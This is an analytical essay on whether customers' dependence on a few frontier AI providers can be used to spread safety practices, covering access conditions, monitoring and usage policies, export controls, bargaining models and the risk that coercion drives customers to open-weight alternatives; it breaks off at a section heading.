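# Can dependence on a few frontier AI providers be used to spread safety practices worldwide?

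## Providers, customers and conditions of access

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Providers are the few companies, most of them American, that develop these models and sell access to them in most of the world. Their customers are the companies, public bodies and software developers that use the models or build products on them. Providers attach conditions to access. Some people think these conditions could spread safety practices to places with few AI rules of their own, while others expect them to push customers towards models with weaker safeguards. Much of the dispute is about where the model runs, who can see the traffic, and what else the customer could use.

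### How a request reaches a model

Suppose an insurer in Portugal builds an assistant to help its staff handle claims. When an employee types a question, the insurer's software adds its own instructions, and perhaps the claim file, and sends it all to the provider's API, the interface through which customers' software uses the provider's models. The request includes a key that identifies the insurer's account. The provider's servers run the model and return an answer, which the insurer's software displays. This is an ordinary commercial arrangement. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers may use its Claude models to power products for their own users, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, likewise lets customers build its API into applications they offer to others.

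The model here is closed, meaning that it runs only on servers the provider controls or authorises, so the insurer never holds a copy. The provider, or a company acting for it, can therefore inspect any request, refuse it, or stop serving the account.

How much the provider sees depends on what it stores. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API traffic for up to 30 days. These may contain prompts, responses and the verdicts of classifiers, automated systems that flag suspicious content. Customers can apply for "zero data retention", which keeps their content out of the logs, but they then become responsible for ensuring that their users follow the rules. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw the exemption from particular customers to investigate or prevent severe misuse. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated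 misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each request alone and then discards it will miss the pattern.

Anthropic may suspend a customer's account if it reasonably believes that the customer or one of the customer's users has broken the usage policy, and it accepts no liability for the resulting losses. It may also end the contract immediately if it believes that the law prohibits the service.

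Many customers buy access through a cloud company instead of directly from the developer. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, offers models from several developers through a service called Bedrock, and Google and Microsoft also resell Claude. Bedrock runs the models in accounts that AWS owns and operates, which the developers cannot access. Until June 2026 developers never saw Bedrock traffic. That month Anthropic released a new frontier model, Claude Fable 5, on Bedrock only to customers who agreed to send Anthropic their prompts and outputs, as InfoQ reported in *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). AWS now stores Fable 5 traffic itself for up to 30 days, checks it for abuse, and does not share it with Anthropic, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. A provider that sells through a reseller may therefore have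 to rely on the reseller to monitor customers. The provider can still cut off access. When a US export directive applied to Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had AWS revoke access for all users.

The developer of an open-weight model, by contrast, publishes the trained parameters (the "weights"), and anyone with enough hardware can then run and alter the model. Users' requests don't go to the developer, so it cannot log them or suspend anyone's account. The hardware requirements can be high. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*. Most customers would in practice rent a model of that size from a hosting company. The host could monitor them, but customers can choose among hosts or buy their own machines without the developer's permission.

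Once a developer has published a model's weights, the licence is its remaining means of controlling how they are used. Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* compared the policies of 30 developers, 12 of which had released the weights of their main models, and judged that difficulty of enforcement was a major limit on such policies, especially for the open developers. Nobody had tested the legality of enforcing one well-known family of restrictive licences, and few people were paid to enforce them. Klyman still thought that a clear policy could dissuade people from prohibited uses even without enforcement, since most companies are not bad actors. That seems right for the Portuguese insurer, but an unenforced policy would not stop a criminal.

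### Which practices, and whose

"Safety practices" here means blocking dangerous uses, having a person review high-stakes decisions, testing systems before release, keeping them secure, and reporting incidents. Providers' published conditions cover some of these in much more detail than others.

Blocking and human review get the most attention. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits a long list of uses, from building biological weapons to breaking into computer systems. It applies to customers and their users, including those who come through a cloud reseller. For decisions in areas such as credit, hiring, medical treatment and insurance, Anthropic requires a qualified person with authority to change the model's recommendation to review it before anyone acts on it. The person affected must also be told that AI played a part. If our insurer wants to refuse a claim on the model's recommendation,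 a qualified employee has to review the recommendation first. If it wants to pay the claim in full, it can skip the review where local law allows, because Anthropic exempts some decisions that are wholly favourable to the individual.

Access conditions cover the other practices in less detail. On testing, Anthropic's contract makes the customer responsible for evaluating whether outputs suit its purpose but does not prescribe how. The contract's closest equivalent to incident reporting is a duty to tell Anthropic promptly about a compromised account. Existing conditions mostly concern what customers do with a model's answers, so a provider that wanted to spread a full set of safety practices through access would need to ask for more, which it could do.

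Conditions of access can bind a bank or hospital that builds on Claude, but a rival developer such as Moonshot can train and release a model without buying anything from Anthropic. Testing a new model for dangerous abilities before release and guarding its weights against theft are mostly the job of developers, so contracts with customers largely don't cover these practices. Providers' terms even discourage rivals from becoming customers. Anthropic, for example, forbids customers to use its services to build competing products or train competing models. This ban protects its business and may also slow the copying of its models' abilities, but it doesn't make competitors test more carefully. Conditions that work well on customers could leave rival developers' practices unchanged, or drive customers who object to the conditions to those rivals.

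### Five channels

Conditions reach customers through five channels.

- Safeguards built into the model are the training and filters that make it refuse a harmful request or block the answer. They act on every request, whether or not the customer has read the contract.
- Contract terms, above all the usage policy, set out what customers may not do and what precautions they must take. They can demand things that no filter can supply, such as a qualified reviewer.
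- Monitoring is the search through traffic for signs of misuse. When Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the customer, slow or limit its access, suspend it or terminate it.
- Identity checks establish who the customer is, much as banks do under know-your-customer rules. In Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and asks organisations for a legal name, address and registration number as well.
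- Government licences are permissions that a state requires before a company may supply a product to certain buyers. The US government briefly demanded them for two closed models in June 2026, on grounds that the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) called "without precedent".

The channels depend on the customer's cooperation to different degrees. A built-in refusal works without it, while a human-review clause depends on it almost entirely, because the provider sees the request and the answer but cannot see, for example, whether a doctor read the answer before the patient did. A customer's terms can also differ from the published policy. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions for some government customers, and Klyman noted that companies in restricted industries may negotiate looser private contracts.

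Licences are the one channel that can reach rival developers directly, through their hardware. The US Commerce Department's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) restricts the supply of advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China. The aim is to keep those companies from using American chips to train advanced models. This leverage comes from control over chips rather than frontier models, however, and the rule restricts who may have computing power without offering it in return for safer conduct.

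### How much a customer will accept

A customer has no reason to accept a condition that costs more than leaving would. Call the value of the frontier model to the customer F, the value of the next-best alternative A, the cost of switching s, and the cost of complying with the conditions c. The customer stays as long as F − c is at least A − s. Rearranged:

c ≤ F − (A − s)

A provider's leverage is the largest burden its conditions can impose before the customer prefers to switch. Suppose a frontier model is worth 100 to an insurer, and the best alternative is worth 85, less 5 for rewriting and retesting the software. The alternative's net value is 80, so the insurer will accept conditions that reduce the frontier model's value by up to 20. If a better alternative worth 92 comes out, its net value is 87 and the limit falls to 13. An improvement of about 8 percent in the alternative has reduced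 the provider's leverage by 35 percent. Because leverage is a small difference between two large numbers, even modest progress by the runner-up can reduce it sharply.

The rule comes from the economics of bargaining between states. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) calls the inequality a participation constraint. The gap between its two sides is the most that a powerful country can demand of a foreign firm or government, and the target will refuse anything more. *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (Frieden, 2026) describes the same idea using the term "outside option", meaning what the target can get by refusing.

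Clayton and colleagues also give a formula for a whole country that loses access to the goods a supplier controls. The loss, in logarithms of output, is:

[β / (σ − 1)] × log[1 / (1 − Ω)]

Here Ω is the share of the country's spending on inputs that goes to those goods, β measures returns to scale, and σ, which must exceed 1, measures how easily other inputs can replace the missing ones. If β is 0.8 and Ω is 0.1, the country loses about 8 percent of its output when substitution is hard (σ = 2) and about 2 percent when it is fairly easy (σ = 5). These values are only illustrative, and no one knows the right σ for frontier models, but the comparison shows that a country's spending on foreign AI is a poor measure of the leverage over it without knowing how replaceable the models are.

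This calculation changes if the alternatives also come with conditions. If the insurer's second choice imposes the same requirement, its net value to the insurer falls by 6, from 80 to 74, and the limit on the first provider's conditions rises from 20 to 26. The shared requirement uses up 6 of that, leaving the first provider with the same 20 as before. A condition that every serious provider imposes therefore doesn't reduce any one provider's leverage, whereas a provider acting alone uses up some of its leverage with each condition.

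Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (2026) surveyed products that promise governments more control over their AI. It found that those from large American companies often change how governments depend on these companies without ending the dependence. A "sovereign" service that still runs an American provider's closed model gives its buyer little bargaining power over that provider.

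The conditions also burden some customers more than others. The 30-day storage requirement for Fable 5 was a minor matter for some companies, but Anthropic itself reports that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models on those terms. InfoQ also quoted a German Reddit user who called the requirement a deal-breaker, though one anonymous comment is thin evidence. In August 2026, OpenAI was testing a rival system that would look for misuse across related requests without retaining business customers' data, as Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). That offer raises A for customers that dislike storage.

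Anthropic redesigned its condition with more than 100 customers. A customer can now keep the data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Automated systems search the data and send warnings to the customer's staff, without review by Anthropic employees. The company credits customer feedback for the change, and it is hard to say how much competition contributed. The new version probably works well against a thief who has stolen a bank's credentials, since the bank would want to know about the theft. It looks weaker when the customer itself misuses the model. AWS lists eligible customers as having zero retention until the end of 2026, so for some months they use the model without the stored data that Anthropic considers necessary for effective detection.

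Providers can also raise the other side of the inequality by offering more to customers who comply. Anthropic lets security researchers apply to a verification programme for access with adjusted safeguards. If passing the check unlocks abilities worth 10 to a customer, F rises by 10, which offsets most of the check's burden on that customer.

The rule predicts only whether a customer stays. A condition that nobody can verify places almost no burden on the customer, who can sign and carry on as before. A provider could therefore add many such clauses without losing a sale or changing anyone's conduct. The rule is also static, because it takes A as given.

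There are three views on using dependence on frontier providers to spread safety practices. The first is that it can work, because frontier models are far enough ahead of the rest that most customers will accept worthwhile conditions to get access. The second is that it backfires, because customers and governments who feel the pressure put money and effort into alternatives, and end up using models with weaker safeguards and no provider watching how they are used. The third is that neither the companies nor their home government should have this power even if it works, since, as Woodward and Rogoyski stress, whoever can grant the rest of the world access can also take it away within days.

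## The case for spreading safety through access

People who think access can spread safety practices have proposed quite different plans, from filters on a single product to treaties about computer chips. The reasoning underneath is similar, though, and has five steps:

1. Only a few suppliers sell the most capable AI, or the chips that developers need to build it.
2. What they sell is much better than the alternatives.
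3. A customer or country therefore loses less by accepting reasonable safety conditions than by going elsewhere.
4. The supplier can see whether the customer complies.
5. Compliance earns something that the supplier can later stop providing, so the customer has a reason to go on complying.

If all five steps hold, a country with no AI law of its own could still end up with safer practices because its companies or government wanted the product. Any step can fail, and some plans need fewer steps than others.

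### Safeguards that come with the product

The argument is strongest when the customer doesn't have to do anything. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argued that developers of potentially dangerous systems should let people use them without giving out copies. Someone who has a copy of a model can retrain it to remove its safeguards or pass it on to others, and the developer can't take it back.

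Shevlane concluded that releasing only part of a model cannot limit people to its beneficial uses. For example, Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could then either produce no text at all or find substitute code online and produce everything the model could, including offensive text.

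The developer of a closed model, by contrast, can withdraw a capability that later turns out to be harmful. If a provider discovers that its model gives useful help with breaking into hospital networks, it can add a filter that screens requests from the Portuguese insurer, a ministry in Kenya and a two-person start-up in Lima. None of them has to agree to the change or even know about it. To get the same result by regulation, each country would have to pass and enforce a law. The developer of an open-weight model could publish a corrected version, but couldn't make anyone switch to it.

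Such a filter hardly affects the insurer, which never asks for help attacking hospitals. A provider can therefore add many similar safeguards without losing ordinary customers, as long as they rarely block legitimate work. These safeguards spread protection against misuse of that provider's model, but they don't make the insurer test its claims assistant or report an incident, and they don't stop a criminal from switching to another model.

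Shevlane anticipated the complaint that this arrangement gives developers too much power. One reply is that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. Another is that open release isn't very democratic either, because it lets each person use a technology but gives them no say in how others use it. These replies are reasonable for people who live under the government that would set the rules, but much less so for a customer abroad.

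### Threats and benefits

Most other safety practices take some effort from customers, so the supplier has to give them a reason to comply. It can threaten to leave customers that refuse worse off than if it had asked for nothing, or it can offer a benefit to those that comply and leave the rest as they were.

Threats and benefits set different limits on what a supplier can ask. Under a threat, the customer must comply or lose the model, so the limit is F − (A − s), as before. Under a benefit, everyone keeps the standard model, and customers that comply get an extra worth b. A customer ends up with F + b − c if it complies and F if it refuses, so it complies when b ≥ c.

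The insurer would accept a burden of up to 20 under a threat, but only up to 10 in exchange for an extra worth 10. When the better alternative comes out, the limit under the threat falls to 13, while the limit for the extra stays at 10 unless the rival offers the same extra. An insurer that finds the extra's condition too burdensome can also decline the extra and remain a customer, still covered by the safeguards built into the standard model.

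A supplier can also combine the two by offering the model plus the extra to customers that comply and nothing to those that refuse, which makes the limit 30 with the original numbers. Benefits are more of a burden on the supplier, which must deliver them every time they work but doesn't have to carry out a threat that works. The line between them can also shift, because announcing that an extra may end becomes a threat once a hospital has built its security work around it.

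### Conditions on countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. To qualify, a country would have to adopt agreed minimum rules and show that it could enforce them. One version of the rules would require a licence for any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, such as 10²⁴ operations. Developers would have to tell their regulator about the data, methods and hardware before training began, and they or outside assessors would evaluate the risks. These rules would cover the testing practices of rival developers, which a provider's contracts with its customers mostly can't.

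Certified countries would then ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. This gives buyers leverage over countries that want to sell AI products. Certified countries could also use uncertified countries' dependence on suppliers by refusing to export chips, models and other AI products to them, but Trager and colleagues treat this as optional.

The proposal is modeled on aviation, among other industries. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries' regulators meet international safety standards, and can ban a country's airlines from operating in the United States if its regulator doesn't. For AI, many countries would have to impose such bans together, and each would be tempted to leave costly enforcement to the others. The proposal would therefore make enforcement a condition of certification, so that a country that kept trading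 with uncertified partners would risk its own access.

The plan relies mainly on threats, with more modest benefits. The new organisation could monitor companies on behalf of poorer countries, and some body would share safe AI technology internationally. As evidence that such regimes work, Trager and colleagues point to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and lists countries that fall short. They report that 76 percent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. This is decent evidence that governments change their rules under this kind of pressure, but it doesn't show that money laundering fell.

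*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) puts more weight on benefits. Member countries would regulate their own frontier developers, share the gains from AI with countries that would otherwise miss out, and jointly control exports of chips and cloud computing so that outsiders couldn't undercut them. The shared benefits would compensate members for the burden of the rules, and could include subsidised use of frontier models, help with adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, or cash. The proposal combines these benefits with a penalty, since countries that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut them off from frontier hardware and software.

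O'Keefe worries that a country might join, collect chips or model weights, and then leave with them. That is a good reason to offer members subsidised API access to closed models, because this access can end the day a country leaves, while the country can keep any weights or cash it received. O'Keefe lists such access as just one option among several.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argued that chips have a similar property. Under Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement", countries could import large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only if an international agency found that they met agreed safeguards. A country could stockpile chips before breaking the rules, but new generations make old ones uncompetitive within months or years, so it would have to keep buying and complying to stay at the frontier. Chip supply is also unusually concentrated,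 with one to three companies at many steps in the supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls.

Belfield's offer is a threat or a benefit depending on the country that receives it. US controls already barred China from buying advanced chips when Belfield wrote, so China would have gained a way to buy them. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia were already large importers, so they would have faced a new condition on their purchases. Belfield concedes that they might resent it.

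### A coalition with something to offer

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a more political bargain in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, block or delay its adversaries' access to them, and use AI to achieve military superiority, which Amodei calls "the stick". The coalition would also offer "the carrot", a share in the benefits of powerful AI, to a widening group of countries that supported it. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to promote peaceful uses of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. Tegmark (2024) quotes the central passage at length in *The Hopium Wars* to attack it.

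In return, however, the coalition would ask countries to support its strategy of promoting democracy. Another passage, reproduced in North's *Some extracts from Dario Amodei's 2024 essay* (2025), justifies letting democracies "set the terms" as a way to avoid being overpowered by authoritarian states and to prevent human-rights abuses in those states. These may be good reasons, but a country could fully support the coalition without testing any models.

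Amodei returned to the idea in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, this time including safety rules. According to the Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, the essay compares frontier systems to aircraft, which should be independently tested and grounded if they fail. The coalition would coordinate regulation, share advanced chips with trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access, with universal membership as a longer-term aspiration. Anthropic's framework of the same title also calls for governments to have the authority to block dangerous deployments. A supplier that accepts such rules in its own country is better placed to ask for them in others.

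A benefit encourages safe conduct only if countries get it for safe conduct, and it isn't clear that they would here. Fudan University's summary describes a coalition of the United States and its allies built around common values. An ally with careless developers might qualify on those grounds, while a careful country outside the alliance might not.

The US government's "AI diffusion" rule had the same problem. It covered advanced chips and the storage of advanced model weights, and sorted countries into three groups (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Close allies faced almost no restrictions, countries under arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, were denied access, and most countries fell in between. Only the middle group had much to gain or lose by its conduct. The Trump administration moved to repeal the rule in May 2025, before it took effect.

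The Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls keeping cutting-edge AI within a small group of US allies a "strategy of control." There may be good military reasons to do that, but it is nearly the opposite of using access as leverage, because a country that will be denied access regardless loses nothing by ignoring safety conditions.

### Defenders first

A narrower proposal, differential access, is to give people who will use AI for defence earlier or less restricted access to the most capable systems. Anthropic's verification programme for security researchers is a small example. It only adds a benefit, because those who don't apply keep the ordinary product.

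The extra capability of closed models can be very valuable. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American government assessment from July 2026 that included 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The open-weight model Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, while the most capable closed models achieved it on about 20 of the 41. The evaluators had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer wouldn't have got those results. If a power company could have got them by proving its identity and agreeing to handle discovered flaws responsibly, it would have had a strong reason to do so. Woodward and Rogoyski also judge that the gap between open and closed models on such tasks is narrowing. As it narrows, the offer of this access becomes less valuable.

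The power company also has to believe that its access will last. If it might lose the model within days for reasons unrelated to its own conduct, it would be wise to keep a second supplier and avoid relying too heavily on the first. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access. A guarantee gives the supplier less power to threaten its customers, but makes access more valuable to them. That may be a good trade for a supplier that wants customers to invest in safer practices.

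### The premises that look weak

Built-in safeguards depend on the fewest premises, since they work on any customer that stays with the provider. The plans for countries depend on nearly all of the premises and are fairly open about which ones are a concern.

This approach works only if the suppliers' advantage lasts. Belfield assumes progress will keep depending on enormous amounts of computing power, and says the proposals would be "much less motivating" if better algorithms or new ways of spreading training across many sites changed that. Controls also give countries a reason to smuggle chips, find cheaper methods and build their own chips. Belfield thought in 2024 that home-grown supply was years if not decades away. O'Keefe accepts that a successful Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken Chips for Peace unless China were a member.

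Staying ahead may itself be dangerous. Tegmark objects that Amodei's coalition has to scale up its AI quickly to keep its lead, that China would respond in kind, and that both sides would then cut corners on safety. On that view, the leverage does safety more harm than good. But Tegmark's own alternative, in which the United States and China each adopt safety standards for domestic reasons, ends with both "jointly strong-arming the rest of the world to follow suit". So he too expects powerful suppliers to impose standards on everyone else. His main objection is to the race that would come first.

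The premise that conduct can be observed is probably the weakest. O'Keefe writes that nobody yet knows whether monitoring and enforcement are possible at an acceptable cost, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. A customs officer can check where a machine came from, but can't tell whether an engineer designed it with help from an uncertified model. A provider can at least see the requests that reach its own servers, so this premise holds better for the use of a closed model than for a country's whole AI industry.

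The suppliers' governments also have to enforce the rules on their own companies. O'Keefe warns that they may be lenient towards national champions, or find it harder to regulate their own AI projects. Some useful safety standards could reveal how the best models work, so leading states may recommend a standard without explaining the technical reasons. Trager and colleagues expect unexplained standards to be less persuasive. They also think a small club of like-minded countries could agree on rules faster than a global body, but that countries outside the club would see those rules as less legitimate and be less likely to follow them.

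## The case that conditions drive customers away

Supporters of access conditions mostly treat customers' dependence as a given that suppliers can use. Critics answer that customers can reduce their dependence, and that each time suppliers use that leverage, they give customers another reason to do so.

### Dependence as power

The argument goes back to the economist Albert Hirschman, whose 1945 book *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* examined how Nazi Germany had arranged its trade to gain leverage over its neighbours. As Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) explain in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, Hirschman accepted that both sides benefit from voluntary trade but pointed out that they needn't benefit equally. The side that would lose less if the trade stopped has power over the other. Hirschman wrote that the natural defence for small countries is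 to avoid doing too much of their trade with any one great power.

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Farrell and Newman extended the idea from pairs of trading partners to networks. Many global networks run through a few hubs, such as the messaging systems that banks use for international payments. A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). Woodward and Rogoyski think frontier AI fits this pattern, with a handful of products and their cloud infrastructure as the hub.

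When a provider monitors customers and suspends their accounts, a ministry in Kenya can't be sure that only the provider's safety team will ever use those powers.

### Why targets build alternatives

In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026), Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger model a dominant country, the hegemon, and the countries that buy from it. Governments first decide whether to subsidise domestic alternatives and whether to restrict the hegemon's product. The hegemon then makes foreign firms a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and firms that refuse lose access. The order matters because a country that has just lost access can't build a replacement payment system in time.

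A hegemon that wants as much as possible pushes every firm to its limit. For the customer of a frontier model, that limit is F − (A − s), so the customer is left with:

F − [F − (A − s)] = A − s

A customer under maximum pressure from its provider keeps exactly what its fallback is worth. The Portuguese insurer, with a frontier model worth 100 and a fallback worth 80 after switching costs, would keep 80. If the frontier model improved to 120, the provider could demand 40 and the insurer would still keep 80. If the fallback improved to 90, the insurer would keep 90, even if it never used the fallback. A customer that expects maximum pressure therefore gains only from improving its fallback.

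In the simplest version of the model, every government subsidises its home alternative and bans the hegemon's product. The hegemon loses all its power, and every country is worse off than if there had been no coercion to defend against. Clayton and colleagues treat this as an extreme case and expect real countries to go only part of the way.

The result also depends on scale effects. A payment system becomes more useful as more people join, so each country that leaves makes it less attractive to the rest. Without such effects, or similar ones that work through prices, the best defensive policy in the economic model is to do nothing. Frontier AI models probably have weaker network effects than payment systems. The insurer gains little when a Brazilian bank uses the same AI model, although the bank's fees help pay for the next model.

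Firms and governments can also respond differently to the same demand. The insurer may sensibly accept a condition that costs it 5, while its government sees thousands of firms accepting similar demands and subsidises an alternative. So widespread compliance this year is poor evidence that the pressure is harmless.

### A small alternative can be enough

A supplier's power falls much faster than its market share. Suppose a hegemon controls a share ω of a country's foreign supply of some input, and σ again measures how easily other foreign supplies can replace it. If the hegemon withdraws, the effective price of the foreign supply rises by a factor of:

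[1 / (1 − ω)]^(1 / (σ − 1))

| Share the hegemon controls | Price multiple if substitution is hard (σ = 2) | Price multiple if it is fairly easy (σ = 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 100 | 3.2 |
| 95% | 20 | 2.1 |
| 85% | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.2 |

When substitution is hard, a hegemon whose market share falls from 95 to 85 percent loses about two-thirds of the price rise it can threaten. Domestic alternatives would make all these effects smaller. Clayton and colleagues argue that a rival with just 10 percent of the market can let a medium-sized economy withstand much of a hegemon's pressure. They point to Russia, which developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones after 2014. They think this helps explain why the 2022 financial sanctions had a somewhat muted effect.

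A provider could therefore keep most of its customers and still lose most of its power over them. That would make it harder to impose burdensome conditions, such as data storage or human review. The loss of power is less worrying for safety overall, because the remaining customers would still use a model with built-in safeguards.

### Why a supplier might bind itself

A supplier can sometimes get more by promising to limit its demands. Suppose the insurer could spend 12 to raise the net value of its fallback from 80 to 97. If it expects the provider to demand the maximum, spending the 12 is worthwhile, because it leaves the insurer with 97 − 12 = 85 instead of 80. The provider can then demand only 3. But if the provider credibly promises never to impose conditions that cost the insurer more than 5, the insurer keeps 95 without spending anything, and the provider gets conditions costing 5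 instead of 3.

Clayton and colleagues prove a version of this for countries. In their basic model, a hegemon that commits to taking a small enough share of the value its customers receive does better than one that makes no such commitment. They interpret institutions such as the World Trade Organization partly as commitments of this kind. They also note that offering a target something extra generally raises less concern about fragmentation than threatening to cut it off, which is another reason to prefer benefits to threats.

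### A fallback as insurance

Customers also have to consider cut-offs unrelated to their own conduct. Suppose suddenly losing the frontier model would cost a company 100, and a tested fallback would save 80 percent of that. If the chance of a cut-off is 1 percent a year, the fallback saves an average of 0.01 × 80 = 0.8 a year. At 10 percent, it saves 8. If the fallback costs 3 a year to maintain, it is worth having once the chance exceeds 3/80, or 3.75 percent, though a cautious company would maintain one at a lower chance.

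A cut-off should raise the company's estimate more if the estimate rested on little evidence. Suppose the 1 percent estimate rested on the equivalent of ten years of records containing a tenth of a cut-off. One cut-off in the following year would raise it to 1.1/11, or 10 percent, and the fallback would be well worth buying. If the estimate had rested on the equivalent of a hundred years of records with one cut-off, it would rise only to 2/101, about 2 percent, and the fallback still wouldn't be worth 3 a year. Companies have been buying frontier models for only a few years, so their estimates should probably move a lot. Restoring access doesn't undo the increase, because the company has still learned that a cut-off can happen.

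Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic infrastructure for running open-weight or licensed models on critical tasks would cost a government from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. They recommend that organisations use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and keep an open-weight fallback as well. They advise storing the weights locally, because a government can close a download site as easily as an API. There were reports in July 2026 that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Organisations also need the hardware to run the weights they store, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3.

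### The argument applied to AI

Woodward and Rogoyski sum up the mechanism as "Coercion invites exit, and repeated coercion accelerates it." In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Lawfare, 2026), Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that when Washington shows that access can vanish overnight, foreign governments and businesses learn that depending on American AI is itself a risk. The easiest alternatives to find are open models, many of them Chinese.

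The distrust predates the June 2026 cut-off. In April, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warned middle powers about relying on AI that they don't control, citing unpredictable American policy. But Chatham House supports the critics only in part. It mainly argues that chip controls alone can't hold China back. It suggests adding controls on who can use frontier models, what they can ask and at what scale, and wants allies to run these controls together.

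*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) is mainly about restrictions on open-weight models, but much of its reasoning also applies to access conditions. If governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to unapproved tools, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western regulation. Auditors could see some of the original activity but would see little of what replaced it. A monitored cloud service with subsidised access would keep more of the activity visible, though people who specifically wanted to avoid oversight would still leave. Gomes would prefer to let model weights circulate widely and build the checks into the chips that run them.

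Gomes's evidence for displacement is mixed. US authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, which shows that some buyers will evade a ban. Gomes also cites a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 69 percent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. But those employees were evading their employers' rules, and many may have been using a large provider's ordinary chatbot. The growth of the model-sharing site Hugging Face to more than two million public models could have many causes, including low cost. If restrictions push people towards foreign cloud companies, those companies gain leverage.

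### What would make conditions backfire

Losing customers over safety conditions can set safety back, but only if those customers are able to leave. Many are. An insurer's claims assistant, for example, doesn't need the best model. A security team that needs the most capable model for finding software flaws has fewer options. Economic coercion between countries also tends to occur where one side is much stronger. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) compares episodes of economic coercion with all pairs among 80 economies. The most lopsided relationships make up 31 percent of the pairs but 71 percent of the episodes. Targets in such relationships may have to comply at first and build alternatives later.

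The conditions themselves must also cause customers to leave. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that period came before the June cut-off. Graylin and Rosenwasser suggest that earlier chip controls pushed Chinese developers to build cheaper, open models. That may be partly true, but low prices would attract customers whatever caused them, and chip controls are different from safety conditions on an insurer. The cut-off also could not have led the Chinese company Z.ai to develop the open model it released the next day, though it may have affected the timing and certainly helped the marketing.

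Finally, the losses from exit have to exceed the gains among customers who stay. The political scientist David Baldwin argued that economic pressure should be judged against what would have happened without it, because full compliance almost never occurs, as *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) notes. Suppose a condition makes each remaining customer safer by g and each departing customer less safe by l. If a share x of customers leaves, the condition does more good than harm when:

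(1 − x)g > xl, or x < g / (g + l)

If losing a customer does four times as much harm as keeping one under the condition does good, the condition is worthwhile as long as fewer than 20 percent of customers leave. The harm could be close to zero when the customer is an insurer that takes its own precautions, but very large when it is a criminal whom the provider would otherwise have caught. One such departure might outweigh the benefit of a thousand insurers reviewing their claims more carefully. A full accounting would also include the future leverage that the provider loses.

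Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and argues only that displacement may cancel the gain. Supporters of conditions can reply that mild, predictable ones would drive few customers away. A human-review clause that costs the insurer 2 still leaves it 18 better off than its fallback. If the insurer knows exactly how to comply, the clause also adds almost nothing to its risk of being cut off.

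Advance notice also reduces the demand for insurance against a cut-off. Suppose a cut-off has a 10 percent chance of happening each year and would cause a company a loss of 100. A fallback that saved 80 percent of that loss would be worth 8 a year. If six months' warning let the company avoid half the loss, a fallback that saved 80 percent of the rest would be worth 4 a year. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend contracts with notice and transition periods. They also want the governments of producing countries to publish their criteria for restricting access and consult allies in advance.

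This reply is convincing for conditions that a provider sets and enforces itself. But a provider that promises six months' notice still has to obey if its government orders it to withdraw a model within days. Europe built its own satellite navigation system despite decades of alliance with Washington, and Woodward and Rogoyski say it did so because such assurances are never fully credible. A customer could be happy with Anthropic's terms and still pay for a fallback because it doesn't trust the US government.

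## Who controls access, and whether they should

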